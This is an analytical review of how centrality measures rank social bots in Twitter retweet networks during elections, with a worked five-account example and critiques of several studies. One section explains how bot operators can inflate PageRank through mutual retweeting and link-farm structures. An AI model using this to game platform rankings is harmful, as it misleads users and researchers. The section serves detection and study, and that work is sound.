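The formula still has to deal with dangling nodes and with the weights of edges. A reader who reaches an account that has retweeted nobody has nowhere to go, so the standard correction sends the reader to a random account. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of AI agents on the site Moltbook, gives a version that covers both. In slightly different symbols:

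$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \left( \sum_{j \to i} PR(j)\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j} + \frac{D}{N} \right)$$

In this version, *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the number of times *j* retweeted *i*, *s<sub>j</sub>* is the total number of retweets *j* made, and *D* is the combined score of all dangling nodes. An account that retweeted a politician nine times and a journalist once gives the politician nine tenths of the score it passes on.

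Even when links are weighted by number of retweets, an account does not pass on more PageRank by retweeting more often. A bot that retweets one politician a thousand times and nobody else passes on as much as a person with the same score whose only retweet was of that politician. An operator needs more accounts to raise the politician's PageRank much further.

### A worked example

An example network has five accounts: a journalist J, a politician P, an ordinary user U, and two bots, B1 and B2. B1, B2 and U each retweet P once, and U and P each retweet J once, so the weights make no difference. J retweets nobody.

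With *d* at 0.85, each account receives 0.15/5, or 0.03, to start with. J is a dangling node, so its score is spread over all five accounts, and each gets a further 0.85/5, or 0.17, of it. Nobody retweets U or the bots, so this is all they get. Call their score *m*, where *m* = 0.03 + 0.17 × *PR*(J). The other scores are multiples of *m*:

- P receives *m*, plus 0.85 of everything the bots have and of half of what U has. That is *m* + 0.85 × 2.5*m*, or 3.125*m*.
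- J receives *m*, plus 0.85 of the other half of U's score and of the whole of P's. That is *m* + 0.85 × (0.5*m* + 3.125*m*), or about 4.081*m*.

The five scores add up to 1, so *m* is 1/10.206. J therefore scores 0.400, P 0.306, and U and each bot 0.098.

Three accounts retweeted the politician, P, and only two retweeted J, but J ranks higher because P was one of those two. P has a high score and retweeted nobody else, so 0.260 of J's score of 0.400 comes from P's retweet.

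For a real network, a computer gives every account the same starting score, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats the calculation with the new scores until they stop changing. In this example, all five accounts start at 0.2. After one round, P leads J by 0.489 to 0.319, because this round reflects only the number of retweeters and how they split their votes. In the second round, P's large score counts toward J's, and J leads by 0.527 to 0.220. The scores then swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle.

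J's lead also depends on the damping factor, *d*. When *d* is below 0.4, P ranks higher, because the reader jumps away too often for P's retweet of J to matter much. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) examines why such reversals occur in directed networks. Keeping *d* at 0.85 makes studies easier to compare, but there is no Twitter-specific reason to consider that value correct.

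The treatment of dangling nodes can matter even more. One option is to let J's score disappear instead of spreading it. The scores then add up to only 0.306, but *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016) points out that their ratios stay the same, and so does the ranking. *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) describes another option, which keeps the reader at the dangling node until the next random jump. J then scores 0.816 and P scores 0.094, so J's score goes from about a third higher than P's to nearly nine times as high.

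Researchers can also delete dangling nodes. According to *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017), this is unlikely to affect the ranking of the remaining nodes much, since dangling nodes pass no score to them. Deletion may be reasonable for web pages, but here it would remove the account with the highest score. In an election study, it could remove every politician who retweets no one.

### Which way the edges run

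In the example, edges run from the retweeter to the author. Some researchers draw them from the author to the retweeter, which is the direction the post travels. This is equally sensible, but it changes what PageRank measures.

With every edge reversed, J points to U and P, and P points to U and both bots. U and the bots now have no outgoing edges, so their scores are spread over all five accounts as J's was before. The results are:

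| Account | Edges from retweeter to author | Edges from author to retweeter |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist J | 0.400 | 0.142 |
| Politician P | 0.306 | 0.202 |
| User U | 0.098 | 0.259 |
| Each bot | 0.098 | 0.199 |

J falls from first place to last. U, which nobody has retweeted, comes first because it retweeted both J and P, and the bots' scores are almost level with the politician's. An account's score now rises when it retweets others, especially others who also retweet. Being retweeted does not raise it. *PageRank beyond the Web* calls this calculation reverse PageRank and says that large values suggest nodes that can reach many others in the graph, as a bot that retweets constantly can.

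The first thing to check in any claim about the PageRank of bots is the direction of the network's edges. A paper's description of its network may be ambiguous, but its explanation of in-degree usually makes the direction clear. In-degree ought to count the accounts that retweeted a user, but in the analysis of Spain's November 2019 election in *BOTTER* (Pastor-Galindo, Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez, 2021), it counts the accounts that the user retweeted.

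### What other measures reward

These studies rarely use PageRank alone. The table below gives the other scores for the same five accounts, with edges running from retweeter to author. Account U can represent a busy retweeting bot, because it retweets more accounts than any other account does and nobody retweets it.

| Measure | J | P | U | Each bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
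| Out-degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PageRank | 0.400 | 0.306 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| HITS authority | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| HITS hub | 0 | 0.146 | 0.382 | 0.236 |
| Eigenvector centrality, ignoring direction | 0.223 | 0.299 | 0.223 | 0.128 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest k-core | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In-degree counts the accounts that retweet a given account, and out-degree counts the accounts it retweets. A busy bot that nobody retweets has an in-degree of zero but may have the highest out-degree in the discussion. The bot's operator controls its out-degree, so a high out-degree isn't evidence that anyone paid attention to the bot.

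HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search) gives each account two scores. An account's authority is the sum of the hub scores of the accounts that retweet it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the accounts it retweets. The program repeatedly calculates each set of scores from the other until they settle. In the table, each set is scaled to add up to 1. The busy bot has no authority but a very high hub score. HITS ranks P above J, the reverse of PageRank's order, because P's retweet adds little authority. P retweets only one account, so its hub score is low no matter how many accounts retweet it.

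Eigenvector centrality gives an account a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. If only incoming edges count, every account in this example scores zero. U and the bots score zero because no one retweets them, so they add nothing to P's score, and U and P in turn add nothing to J's. PageRank avoids this by giving every account a small baseline score.

Researchers can also avoid this problem by ignoring the direction of the edges. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues give a formula that adds up the scores of all an account's neighbours, with no mention of direction. U then ties with the journalist, and each bot scores 43% as much as the politician simply because it retweeted the politician. With this version, a bot can become central by retweeting popular accounts, even if no person retweets the bot. Researchers who report high eigenvector centrality for bots need to state which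 version they used.

Betweenness counts how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. P scores 2 because the shortest paths from both bots to J go through P. If edge direction counts, an account that nobody retweets can't lie on a path between two others, so the busy bot scores zero. If direction is ignored, a bot that retweets accounts from two otherwise separate groups may score very highly because it is the only connection between them. Twitter's retweet data leave out the relays, so betweenness calculated from them doesn't show who relays messages.

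A k-core keeps only accounts that are each connected to at least k others in the core. In this example, the 2-core excludes the bots and keeps J, P and U, because each is connected to the other two. If B1 had also retweeted J, it would have stayed in. Retweeting and being retweeted both count as connections here, so a bot that retweets a hundred well-connected accounts can be in a core with a high k even if nobody retweets it. If the share of bots rises as k increases, that may partly reflect how much they retweet.

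### How accounts can inflate their PageRank

An operator who runs many accounts can raise their PageRank under the retweeter-to-author convention by having them retweet each other, even though a score that depends on what other accounts do should be harder to fake. If B1 and B2 in the example stop retweeting P and retweet only each other, each scores 0.362, while J drops to 0.143 and P to 0.077. The two bots score high because a random reader who lands on either one goes back and forth between them until the next jump.

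The trick gives each of the two bots a score 6.7 times (1/0.15) that of an account nobody retweets. This is still small next to the score of an account with thousands of retweeters, so the bots would not overtake a famous journalist in a network of a million accounts. The trick could still mislead a study that compares averages, because in most discussions a large share of the human accounts have no retweeters.

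An operator can do much better by concentrating the effect on one account. If 100 bots retweet only a single leader, and the leader retweets each of them, the leader's score is about 310 times the minimum. A structure like this built from web pages is called a link farm.

Gayo-Avello tested how far something similar had happened on Twitter. His study first appeared in 2010 and came out in a journal in 2013, according to the survey *Measuring user influence on Twitter* (2015). An edge in his network means that one account follows another. Many users at the time thought it polite to follow back anyone who followed them, and some had software do it automatically. Spammers exploited this by following people in bulk. On average, the spammers in his data had 3,203 followers and followed 3,156 accounts, while the average user had 82 followers and followed 82 accounts.

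He collected 27.9 million English-language tweets from January to August 2009 and mapped who followed whom among 1.8 million of their authors. He identified spammers with a program that looked for links, typical spam words and certain patterns in user names, with a precision of 87%. He also identified a larger group of "aggressive marketers", whose profiles resembled the spammers'. To test whether a ranking made sense, he used accounts that Twitter had verified, assuming that a good method should place them near the top.

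The table shows each group's share of the total score. Verified accounts made up 0.3% of the network, spammers 0.25% and marketers about 1.2%.

| Method | Verified accounts | Spammers | Marketers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 12.7% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| HITS authority | 1.65% | 5.2% | 11% |
| TunkRank | 21.5% | 0.74% | 1.9% |
| PageRank with discounted exchanges | 10.9% | 0.22% | 1.05% |

Spammers' share of total PageRank was more than five times their share of the network's users, and half of them ranked in the top 10% of users. This is quite a strong result, given that Twitter had already removed many of the worst offenders. About half of the spammers Gayo-Avello detected were missing from the network by the time he mapped it. But verified accounts' share of PageRank was over 40 times their share of users, so PageRank still separated the two groups.

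HITS failed badly, giving spammers and marketers together nearly ten times as much authority as the verified accounts. Judging by the formulas, this is probably because PageRank divides an account's score among the accounts it follows, while HITS does not. An account that follows 10,000 others passes each of them a ten-thousandth of its score in PageRank but gives each its full support in HITS. Mass followers who follow one another therefore raise each other's hub and authority scores together.

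Daniel Tunkelang's TunkRank estimates how many people will read an account's tweets. It assumes that followers divide their attention among everyone they follow and pass on only a small fraction of what they read, which Gayo-Avello set at 2.87%. Rearranging its formula shows that it ranks accounts exactly as PageRank would with a damping factor of about 0.03. At that setting, the random reader almost never follows a second edge, so little score circulates among accounts that follow one another. Part of the improvement in the table comes instead from TunkRank leaving out the small equal amount that PageRank gives every account.

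Gayo-Avello's remedy was to reduce the votes of accounts that appear to exchange follows. He divided each account's number of followers by the number it follows, repeated the calculation without mutual follows, and kept the lower result. For instance, an account with 25,000 followers that follows 30,000, with 20,000 mutual, has a ratio of 0.83, which falls to 0.5 without the mutual follows. He then used the lower ratio to scale down the score that the account passes to others. This doesn't change the account's own score, so a spammer gains nothing directly by changing its behaviour, but spammers who follow one another all get lower scores.

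The spammers' share of PageRank fell by 84% and the marketers' by 68%, while the verified accounts lost only about a seventh of theirs. The remedy worked less well for ranking users. About 40% of the spammers' scores dropped to nearly zero, but the rest of the spammers were still in the top 30% of users.

These figures can't be applied directly to retweet networks. Following an account back has no downside and soon goes unnoticed, whereas retweeting a stranger's advertisement shows it to one's own followers, so people are presumably less willing to reciprocate. Inflated scores in a retweet network are more likely to come from bots that retweet one another. Researchers can check for this by deleting all retweets between accounts labelled as bots and recalculating PageRank. If the bots' scores fall sharply, they were central mainly because they retweeted one another.

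## The case that bots act from the edge of the network

An operator can make a bot retweet as often as the platform allows, but can't make anyone retweet the bot. Most people have little reason to repeat an unknown account's posts, and politicians and newspapers have even less. On this view, if edges run from the retweeter to the author, bots have many outgoing edges but few incoming ones, especially from central accounts, so PageRank should rank them low.

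Bots at the edge of the network could still have an effect. A bot without an audience can retweet a politician, which raises the post's retweet count and may make it look more popular. Bots would then matter mainly by promoting human hubs, the accounts that many people already retweet. The main evidence comes from Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017, Spain's general election of November 2019 and the British election a month later.

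### Human accounts ahead in Catalonia

Catalonia held its referendum on 1 October 2017, despite the Spanish government's opposition. For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected tweets from 22 September to 3 October through Twitter's search service, using terms such as #Catalunya, #referendum and #1Oct. Their abstract mentions nearly 4 million posts by almost a million users, but their methods section gives 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 users. The lower user count fits their other results better, because they labelled nearly one in three accounts as bots and refer to more than 300,000 human users, which is consistent with two thirds of 523,000.

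The labels came from the kind of classifier that Ferrara had built for the French election. It applied logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to ten features of an account's profile data. In cross-validation it found 99% of the bots but also labelled 12% of the humans as bots. If those rates held in Catalonia, about a quarter of the accounts were bots, and more than a quarter of the accounts labelled as bots were human. If the mislabelled humans were typical users, the true gap in centrality between humans and bots is wider than the measured one, but if they were mostly obscure users, it may be narrower.

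Accounts labelled as bots wrote 23.6% of the posts, which is less than their share of accounts. The average bot posted about two thirds as much as the average human. Bots wrote a larger share of the replies, 38.8%. Interactions from bots to humans made up 19% of all interactions, and about three quarters of these were retweets. Bots may be more active in other discussions. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* reports more bot activity in tweets about the climate movement Extinction Rebellion than in Catalonia, even with stricter thresholds.

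For the network analysis, Stella and colleagues kept only strong ties, in which one account had retweeted another at least once and had also replied to or mentioned it. This removes many chance interactions without requiring an arbitrary minimum number of retweets. It left a core of about 12,000 accounts, roughly 2% of those in the collection, and about 16,000 ties. The ties point to the account that receives the interaction, so here an account's PageRank does rise with the attention it receives from others.

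The researchers then divided the core using the Fiedler vector, which assigns each account a positive or negative number so that connected accounts tend to have similar values. Splitting the accounts by sign gives two groups with few ties between them. Each group had about 6,300 accounts, and bots made up 18% of one and 12% of the other. To identify the groups, the researchers looked at which hashtags appeared together. The first group linked independence with words such as "fight", "dictatorship" and "police violence", so they called its members Independentists. They called the second group Constitutionalists.

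Bots were therefore about 15% of the core but nearly a third of all accounts, so a human account was almost three times as likely as a bot to belong to the core. This supports the view that bots were marginal, although the definition of a strong tie accounts for some of the difference. A bot that only retweets can't form a strong tie, so it enters the core only if another account forms one with it.

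Human accounts also ranked higher within the core. With a damping factor of 0.85, their average PageRank was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for bots, a ratio of about 1.8. Both averages look ten times too high, because PageRank scores add up to 1 and the average for 12,000 accounts must therefore be about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the exponent, which would not change the ratio.

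The ratio of 1.8 understates how much more attention human accounts received, because PageRank gives every account a baseline score. However, a few very popular people can greatly raise the human average, so the ratio doesn't establish that a typical human was more central than a typical bot. A later study of the same referendum separated verified accounts from other humans.

Bots were marginal on average, but not equally so on both sides. People did interact with them, and Independentist humans directed almost 100 times as many interactions at bots as Constitutionalist humans did.

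### Promoting accounts that were already popular

Stella and colleagues argue that bots made up for their poor position by concentrating on human hubs. They ranked human accounts by the interactions they received from bots and again by those they received from other humans, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of accounts in the same order, and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Here it was about 0.62, which would mean agreement on 81% of pairs if there were no ties in rank. The humans who attracted the most interactions from other humans thus tended to attract the most from bots too.

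When the researchers repeated the calculation on randomised networks with the same degree distribution, the correlation disappeared. They took this as support for strategic targeting. The result makes coincidence unlikely, but a simple bot that retweets whatever is trending could produce the same pattern without any strategy, because it would mostly retweet popular accounts. Another reason for doubt is that human interactions favoured the best-connected bots even more strongly, with a tau of about 0.75, and those people presumably had no plan to target leading bots.

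The test's outcome also depends on how the researchers randomised the network. If they had kept each account's number of incoming ties and changed only where the ties came from, some correlation should have remained, because a politician with a thousand ties would still have received more from both bots and humans than a user with ten. The correlation disappeared, which suggests that they kept the overall distribution of incoming ties but changed which accounts were popular. If so, the test can't separate deliberate targeting from a shared tendency to interact with popular accounts.

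The evidence about what the bots promoted is better. The researchers manually coded 2,413 tweets and found that bots mainly passed on news headlines from hubs. The bots' interactions with humans also had the same average sentiment as human interactions within each group, negative among Independentists and positive among Constitutionalists. One would expect this of accounts that repeat posts already circulating around them.

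Bots apparently produced some of their material themselves, since the strongly negative hashtag associations among Independentists, including those around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts"), came only from bots. Stella and colleagues concluded that bots increased people's exposure to inflammatory content. This is plausible given their data on what bots posted and whom they addressed, but the data don't measure how many people saw the posts or changed their behaviour.

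### The outer shell in Spain's 2019 election

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues tested their BOTTER framework on a much larger network. They used 46 political hashtags to collect 39.3 million retweets involving 2.8 million accounts between 4 October and 11 November 2019. To make the calculations manageable, they analysed a random fifth of the retweets, about 7.9 million, which involved 1.3 million accounts.

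The researchers scored the accounts with BotometerLite and split the scored accounts into three groups at the 70th and 90th percentiles. About 271,000 accounts had no score because Twitter had suspended them or their profiles were private. The researchers also assigned each account to a k-shell, which contains the accounts that belong to the k-core but not to the next, denser core. The highest shell was 97.

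| Group | Bot score | Accounts | Shells where the group exceeded its overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely humans | Below 0.19 | 709,212 | Most shells up to 65 |
| Likely semi-bots | 0.19 to 0.37 | 208,836 | Generally those above 65 |
| Likely bots | 0.37 and above | 109,257 | Shell 1 |

Likely bots were concentrated in the outermost shell and scarce elsewhere. This is good evidence that bots act from the edge of the network, because a bot can normally reach a denser core just by retweeting a lot, yet most of the likely bots did not reach one.

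The sampling may exaggerate the result. An account that retweeted five different people in the full collection would, on average, keep only one of those edges in a one-fifth sample, and an account with one edge can't get beyond shell 1. Human accounts lose edges too, but the loss matters more for whichever group is less active.

The accounts in the core are harder to interpret. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues describe the middle group as partly automated and consider it potentially more threatening than the likely bots. However, an ordinary person's account with an unusual profile may get the same score as a partly automated one. A study using the common threshold of 0.5 would have classified the whole group as human, found a core full of human accounts, and reported stronger support for the view that bots act from the edge.

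### How many retweets depended on bots

One result seems to contradict the view that bots are marginal. When Pastor-Galindo and colleagues removed accounts in order of bot score, removing the likely bots cut total retweets by 40%. These accounts were only about 10% of those scored, so the researchers concluded that bots had destabilised the network's normal activity.

Other figures in the paper suggest a different explanation. It gives the number of accounts and the average number of retweets per account for three networks: likely humans alone, likely humans with semi-bots, and all three groups. Multiplying these gives the total retweets in each network, and the differences between them show how many disappear with each group:

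| Accounts removed, in order | Retweets lost | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts without a score | 2.18 million | 28% |
| Likely bots | 0.74 million | 9% |
| Likely semi-bots | 1.79 million | 23% |
| Likely humans | 3.16 million | 40% |

Removing the likely bots alone causes a loss of 9%. The loss comes close to 40%, at 37%, only if the accounts without a score are removed too. The last two rows also match the paper's approximate figures of 20% for semi-bots and 40% for humans. The published result therefore probably includes every retweet that involved a suspended or private account. Some of the suspended accounts may have been bots, but the paper doesn't provide enough information to tell how many.

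Counting only the scored accounts, likely bots were involved in 13% of retweets. A random group of the same size would have been involved in about 20%, since either of the two accounts in a retweet could belong to the group. By this calculation, likely bots took part in fewer retweets than expected for a group their size, so the apparent counterexample supports the edge view.

The removal test also measured how much the network broke apart. Removing the likely bots shrank the largest connected part about as much as removing the same number of random accounts, so the bots were not holding otherwise separate communities together.

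### Two readings of a PageRank result

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues also found that average PageRank fell as the bot score rose. This seems to agree with the Catalan result, but it is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the direction of its edges. They define edges as running from the retweeter to the author, but interpret in-degree as if edges ran the other way. They then link the PageRank result to in-degree. If that explanation is right, bots' low PageRank reflects how few accounts they retweeted and doesn't show that other accounts ignored them.

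Another result in the paper suggests that the original definition may be right. The tenth of accounts with the lowest bot scores had an average in-strength (in-degree with repeated retweets counted) above 30, compared with about 5 at most for the others. If in-strength measured the retweets an account made, likely humans would have made roughly 80% of all retweets or more. But in the paper's daily figures, which credit each retweet to the account that made it, likely humans made less than 70% of retweets, although they were 70% of accounts, and semi-bots made more than 20%, although they were 20% of accounts.

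The numbers make more sense if in-strength measures retweets received. The tenth of accounts with the lowest bot scores would then include politicians and newspapers whose posts many people retweet. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues suggest that this group may contain verified or influential accounts. In that case, PageRank measured attention from others, and its decline as bot scores rise is evidence that bots act from the edge of the network.

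From the paper alone, the PageRank finding is too ambiguous to support either side, but the published code would show which way the edges pointed. The claim that semi-bots were the most popular group is uncertain for the same reason, because the measure behind it may instead show that they retweeted the most.

The findings about likely bots depend less on which direction of connection represents popularity. These accounts averaged between two and three connections in one direction and fewer than the semi-bots' four to five in the other, so they had few retweeters and retweeted few accounts in either case. Their concentration in shell 1 and their small share of retweets don't depend on direction.

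Likely bots did better on eigenvector centrality, where only the tenth of accounts with the lowest bot scores ranked higher. Because the paper's formula ignores the direction of connections, a single connection to a party leader can be enough for a high centrality score. Many likely bots may have had very few connections but an important neighbour. This fits the idea that bots promote hubs from the edge of the network, although it doesn't show that the hubs benefited.

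### Who retweeted bots during the Brexit election

*Brexit and bots* (Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco, 2021), a study of the British election of 12 December 2019, gives more direct evidence on whether well-placed accounts retweet bots. It covers over 10 million posts containing the word "Brexit" from more than a million accounts between 20 November and 23 December. It uses Botometer's complete automation probability with a threshold of 0.43, which labels the top 7% of users as bots. It counts all verified accounts as genuine and keeps suspended accounts separate.

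The table shows how each type of account divided its retweets:

| Account that retweets | Bots | Suspended accounts | Other unverified accounts | Verified accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 3.69% | 3.86% | 43.85% | 48.60% |
| Other unverified accounts | 0.72% | 3.45% | 54.11% | 41.72% |
| Verified accounts | 0.47% | 0.82% | 34.43% | 64.28% |

Less than 1% of retweets by ordinary accounts were of bots, and verified accounts retweeted bots even less. Nearly half of bots' retweets were of verified accounts. Bots were about five times as likely as ordinary accounts to retweet a bot, but these retweets were too rare to move many bots towards the centre of the network.

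Bruno and colleagues suggest that bots avoided attention and worked only to make genuine accounts more visible and credible. That may have been the plan, but bots that tried and failed to attract retweets would produce the same figures. The suspended accounts, some of which may also have been automated, received several times as many retweets from ordinary accounts as the labelled bots did.

Bots also interacted more with humans than with other bots in a study of hand-labelled accounts. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) covers six political discussions in the United States, France and Hungary, including the Black Lives Matter protests and the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails. Annotators labelled about 300 active accounts in each discussion, roughly a tenth of them as bots.

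The agreement is useful because it doesn't depend on a detector such as Botometer. It is weaker evidence that bots retweet heavily, since the annotators were told to treat a high ratio of retweets to original posts as a sign of automation. The researchers also chose the accounts from those that retweeted the most people or had the most retweeters, so the sample was unlikely to include quiet bots.

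### Bots that barely take part

Bruno and colleagues also measured each account's position within its community, a group of accounts that mostly retweet one another. They ignored the direction of retweets and counted each pair of accounts once. An account's participation score is 0 if all its connections are in one community, and 0.5 if they are split equally between two. Its relevance score rises with the number of connections it has in its own community, relative to other members.

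Bots scored low on both measures. They were usually at the edge of a single community, and the difference between them and other users was statistically significant on almost every day. This difference widened in the week before the election, when the share of bots rose from about 2% to 11%. The new bots were less active than the earlier ones.

Low activity explains at least part of this result. An account that retweets one person and is never retweeted has a participation score of 0, because a single connection can't be split between communities. Its relevance score is also 0 if everyone else in its community has at least one connection there. A human account that retweeted only one post about Brexit would score just as low. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that many bots retweeted only once or a few times and that this may have lowered both scores.

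Some bots retweet and post all day, but the typical account labelled as a bot appears to be much quieter. In Catalonia the average bot posted less than the average human, and in Spain likely bots retweeted few accounts. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) found that human accounts in Brazil consistently relied on retweets, while bots took part more through replies, especially the bots identified with the most confidence. It interprets the replies as a deliberate way to enter and perhaps disrupt conversations.

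A fairer test would compare bots with humans who are equally active. *Down the bot hole* (2020) partly does this by separating hyperactive accounts from ordinary ones in discussion about the US presidential election. Among ordinary accounts, humans were closer to the centre of the retweet network than bots, so activity alone may not explain the gap. Among hyperactive accounts, bots were closer to the centre than humans and were especially common in the innermost cores. These bots may have reached the centre largely through their own retweeting.

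The edge view also does not hold for every election. For Italy's vote of March 2018, *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* (2018) measured an account's centrality as the chance of reaching it by exploring the network at random, the idea that underlies PageRank. By this measure, bots were almost twice as central as humans, and 43% of retweets by humans were of bots' posts.

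## The case that bots hold more central places than their numbers suggest

The Italian result fits a second view, that bots are few but hold a surprising number of the most central places. Retweets are very unequally distributed, so the average bot can be obscure while a few dozen others rank beside party leaders and newspapers. Those few dozen would barely change an average like the one from Catalonia. On this view, the better test is to count the bots among the 50 or 100 most central accounts.

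Poor detection may even strengthen the argument. If a detector is precise but has low recall, the top ranks probably contain more bots than it counts.

### The top ranks in three conversations

In *Bots in Nets*, Schuchard, Crooks and colleagues (2019) examined three Twitter conversations from 2016, about the US presidential primaries in February, the conflict in Ukraine in August, and political censorship in Turkey in December, when the government twice blocked Twitter. They collected 30.4 million tweets by 5.2 million accounts and checked the accounts against DeBot's archive of bots that post in sync.

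| Conversation | Bots | Share of accounts | Share of tweets | Share of retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primaries | 6,875 | 0.20% | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| Ukraine conflict | 2,486 | 0.65% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Turkish censorship | 5,300 | 0.38% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

In the US retweet network, bots held 43 of the top 100 places by eigenvector centrality and four of the top ten. In the Ukrainian network, they held 21 of the top 100 and five of the top ten.

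The team then repeated the analysis on exactly four weeks of each conversation, 28.6 million tweets in all, and added in-degree, out-degree and PageRank. Bots were again about 0.3% of accounts, but they held 18 of the top 50 places by eigenvector centrality in the US network (36%) and 15 in the Ukrainian one (30%). Choosing accounts at random would put, on average, one bot in every ten such lists for the United States and one in every three for Ukraine. No bot kept a high rank in the Turkish conversation.

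Bots also kept their share of the top places when the researchers recalculated the ranks at the end of each week. By the end, they held seven of the top ten places by out-degree in the US network. However, each weekly network included all the earlier weeks, so an account that retweeted heavily in the first week carried those connections forward. Separate weekly networks would have been a stricter test of whether the ranks were stable.

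Bots ranked much higher on out-degree and eigenvector centrality than on the measures that depend on other people's retweets. The researchers pointed out that anyone who looked only at degree and PageRank would have missed the bots' high ranks, and they took this as a reason to use many measures. It is also a reason to ask what kind of activity produces a high score on the measures where bots did well.

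### Heavy retweeters among casual users

Bots' share of all accounts is a poor baseline here because DeBot finds only accounts that post a lot. In the table above, the average bot in the US conversation posted 274 tweets, 211 of them retweets. The average human posted fewer than seven, about four of them retweets. The share of accounts that tweeted only once was 53 percentage points higher among humans than among bots.

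The gap between bots' 0.2% share of accounts and their 36% share of the top 50 therefore comes largely from comparing very active accounts with a population that mostly took part only briefly. Bots made about 10% of the retweets in the US conversation, so their share of the top places was three to four times their share of retweets, compared with 180 times their share of accounts. This is still a notable excess, but a proper comparison would use human accounts that retweeted as much as the bots did.

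Some of the accounts counted as bots belonged to well-known news outlets. DeBot had flagged the account of *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, but not those of CNN or the Associated Press, apparently because it had never checked them. It flagged Fox News in 2018, too late for the researchers to count it. They suggested that future work might leave out verified accounts and should use more than one detector, as Schuchard and Crooks later did for the 2018 midterms.

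### What a high eigenvector centrality shows

An account that mostly retweets others can easily reach a high eigenvector centrality if the calculation ignores the direction of the edges. If the calculation counts only incoming edges, the account needs retweets from accounts that score highly themselves. Scores then build up in groups whose members retweet one another, so bots that exchange retweets with a group of enthusiasts could score very highly.

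Schuchard and colleagues define the measure without mentioning direction, but they calculated it with NetworkX, a software library that counts incoming edges when the network is directed, so the second version is perhaps more likely. They also found that the top two accounts in the Ukrainian network were bots with rather few connections, and suggested that these bots had connected to popular accounts while avoiding popularity, or detection, themselves.

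The weaker result on PageRank helps explain the bots' position under either version. Bots that rank high on eigenvector centrality but not on PageRank probably owe their position to their own retweeting, or to support from accounts that retweet so widely that they pass on little PageRank to each account they retweet. In either case, the bots have received little exclusive attention from prominent users.

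The researchers looked more closely at the highest-ranked bot in the US network, the highest-ranked bot in the Ukrainian network, and each bot's direct neighbours. Humans accounted for about 70% of the retweeting in the US group and 45% in the Ukrainian group. People were therefore active around these bots, but some of the retweets may have been between neighbours, which would not show interest in the bot.

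### Bots in the dense core

Several other studies rely on k-cores, which a bot can usually enter through its own retweeting alone.

Woolley and Guilbeault (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, used a stricter rule, linking two accounts only if each had retweeted the other. Their data came from 17 million tweets posted between 1 and 11 November 2016, around the presidential election. BotOrNot could classify 157,504 accounts, and it labelled 15,805 of them as bots. The largest connected network of mutual retweeters had 38,306 accounts, including 3,517 bots. Nearly a third of these bots were in cores with a k of at least 10.

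This is some of the better evidence against the view that bots sit at the edge of the network, since a bot can't exchange retweets with ten other accounts unless they retweet it back. But it doesn't establish that bots were more central than their numbers suggest. They made up 10.0% of the classified accounts and 9.2% of the mutual network, so they were about as likely as other accounts to be in it. Some of their partners may also have been bots, because accounts under the same control would be expected to retweet each other.

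Shao, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, used a system called Hoaxy to collect every tweet that linked to a list of websites known for hoaxes, conspiracy theories and misleading news. Their network for the six months before the 2016 election had 227,363 accounts. They ran Botometer on up to 2,000 accounts from each k-shell and found that the average bot score rose sharply towards the network's centre.

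Even so, about 75% of the accounts in the innermost core were human by the usual threshold of 0.5. In about a quarter of the retweets there, a human retweeted a bot. If every account in the core had retweeted, and been retweeted, at the same rate, the figure would have been 19% (0.75 × 0.25), so people in the core retweeted bots at least as often as one would expect from the bots' share of accounts. But these people habitually spread dubious articles, so the result can't be extended to everyone who discussed the election.

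Shao and colleagues also found that in-strength matched membership of the core better than out-strength, betweenness or PageRank did. Their edges run from the author to the retweeter, the reverse of the usual convention in this report, so an account's in-strength is the number of retweets it made. Most core accounts were therefore in the core because they retweeted a great deal.

The researchers then listed the ten most central core accounts on each measure and asked three people to label them by eye. "Bot" was the most common label on every list, given to six of the ten accounts on both the betweenness and PageRank lists and to four of the ten on each of the others. The PageRank list is weaker support for this view than it sounds, because with edges in this direction, retweeting raises an account's own PageRank.

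In a simulation, disconnecting the ten most retweeted accounts greatly reduced the spread of the articles, while disconnecting the heaviest retweeters had much less effect. Part of this difference comes from the data, because removing a retweeter removes only that account's own retweets, not those of people who saw the post through it.

### Conservative bots and hyperactive bots

In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) found that the rise towards the core may be limited to some bots. They collected 2.6 million tweets by 997,406 accounts in the six weeks around the 2018 US midterms. They classified 21% of the accounts as bots, using a Botometer threshold of 0.3, which they considered equivalent to 0.5 in earlier versions. They labelled accounts as liberal or conservative by the news sites the accounts linked to, and used the retweet network to label those that had shared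 no such links.

As k rose from 0 to 30, conservative bots made up a larger share of the core, while the share of liberal bots hardly changed. Conservative bots also retweeted the most widely. In the network of all collected accounts, they retweeted an average of 7.8 accounts each, compared with 3.7 for liberal bots, 4.1 for conservative humans and 2.7 for liberal humans.

Conservative bots also had the highest average in-degree, which matters more for this view because it shows that they received attention as well as being active. Some of that attention came from one another, as 43% of their retweets were of other conservative bots.

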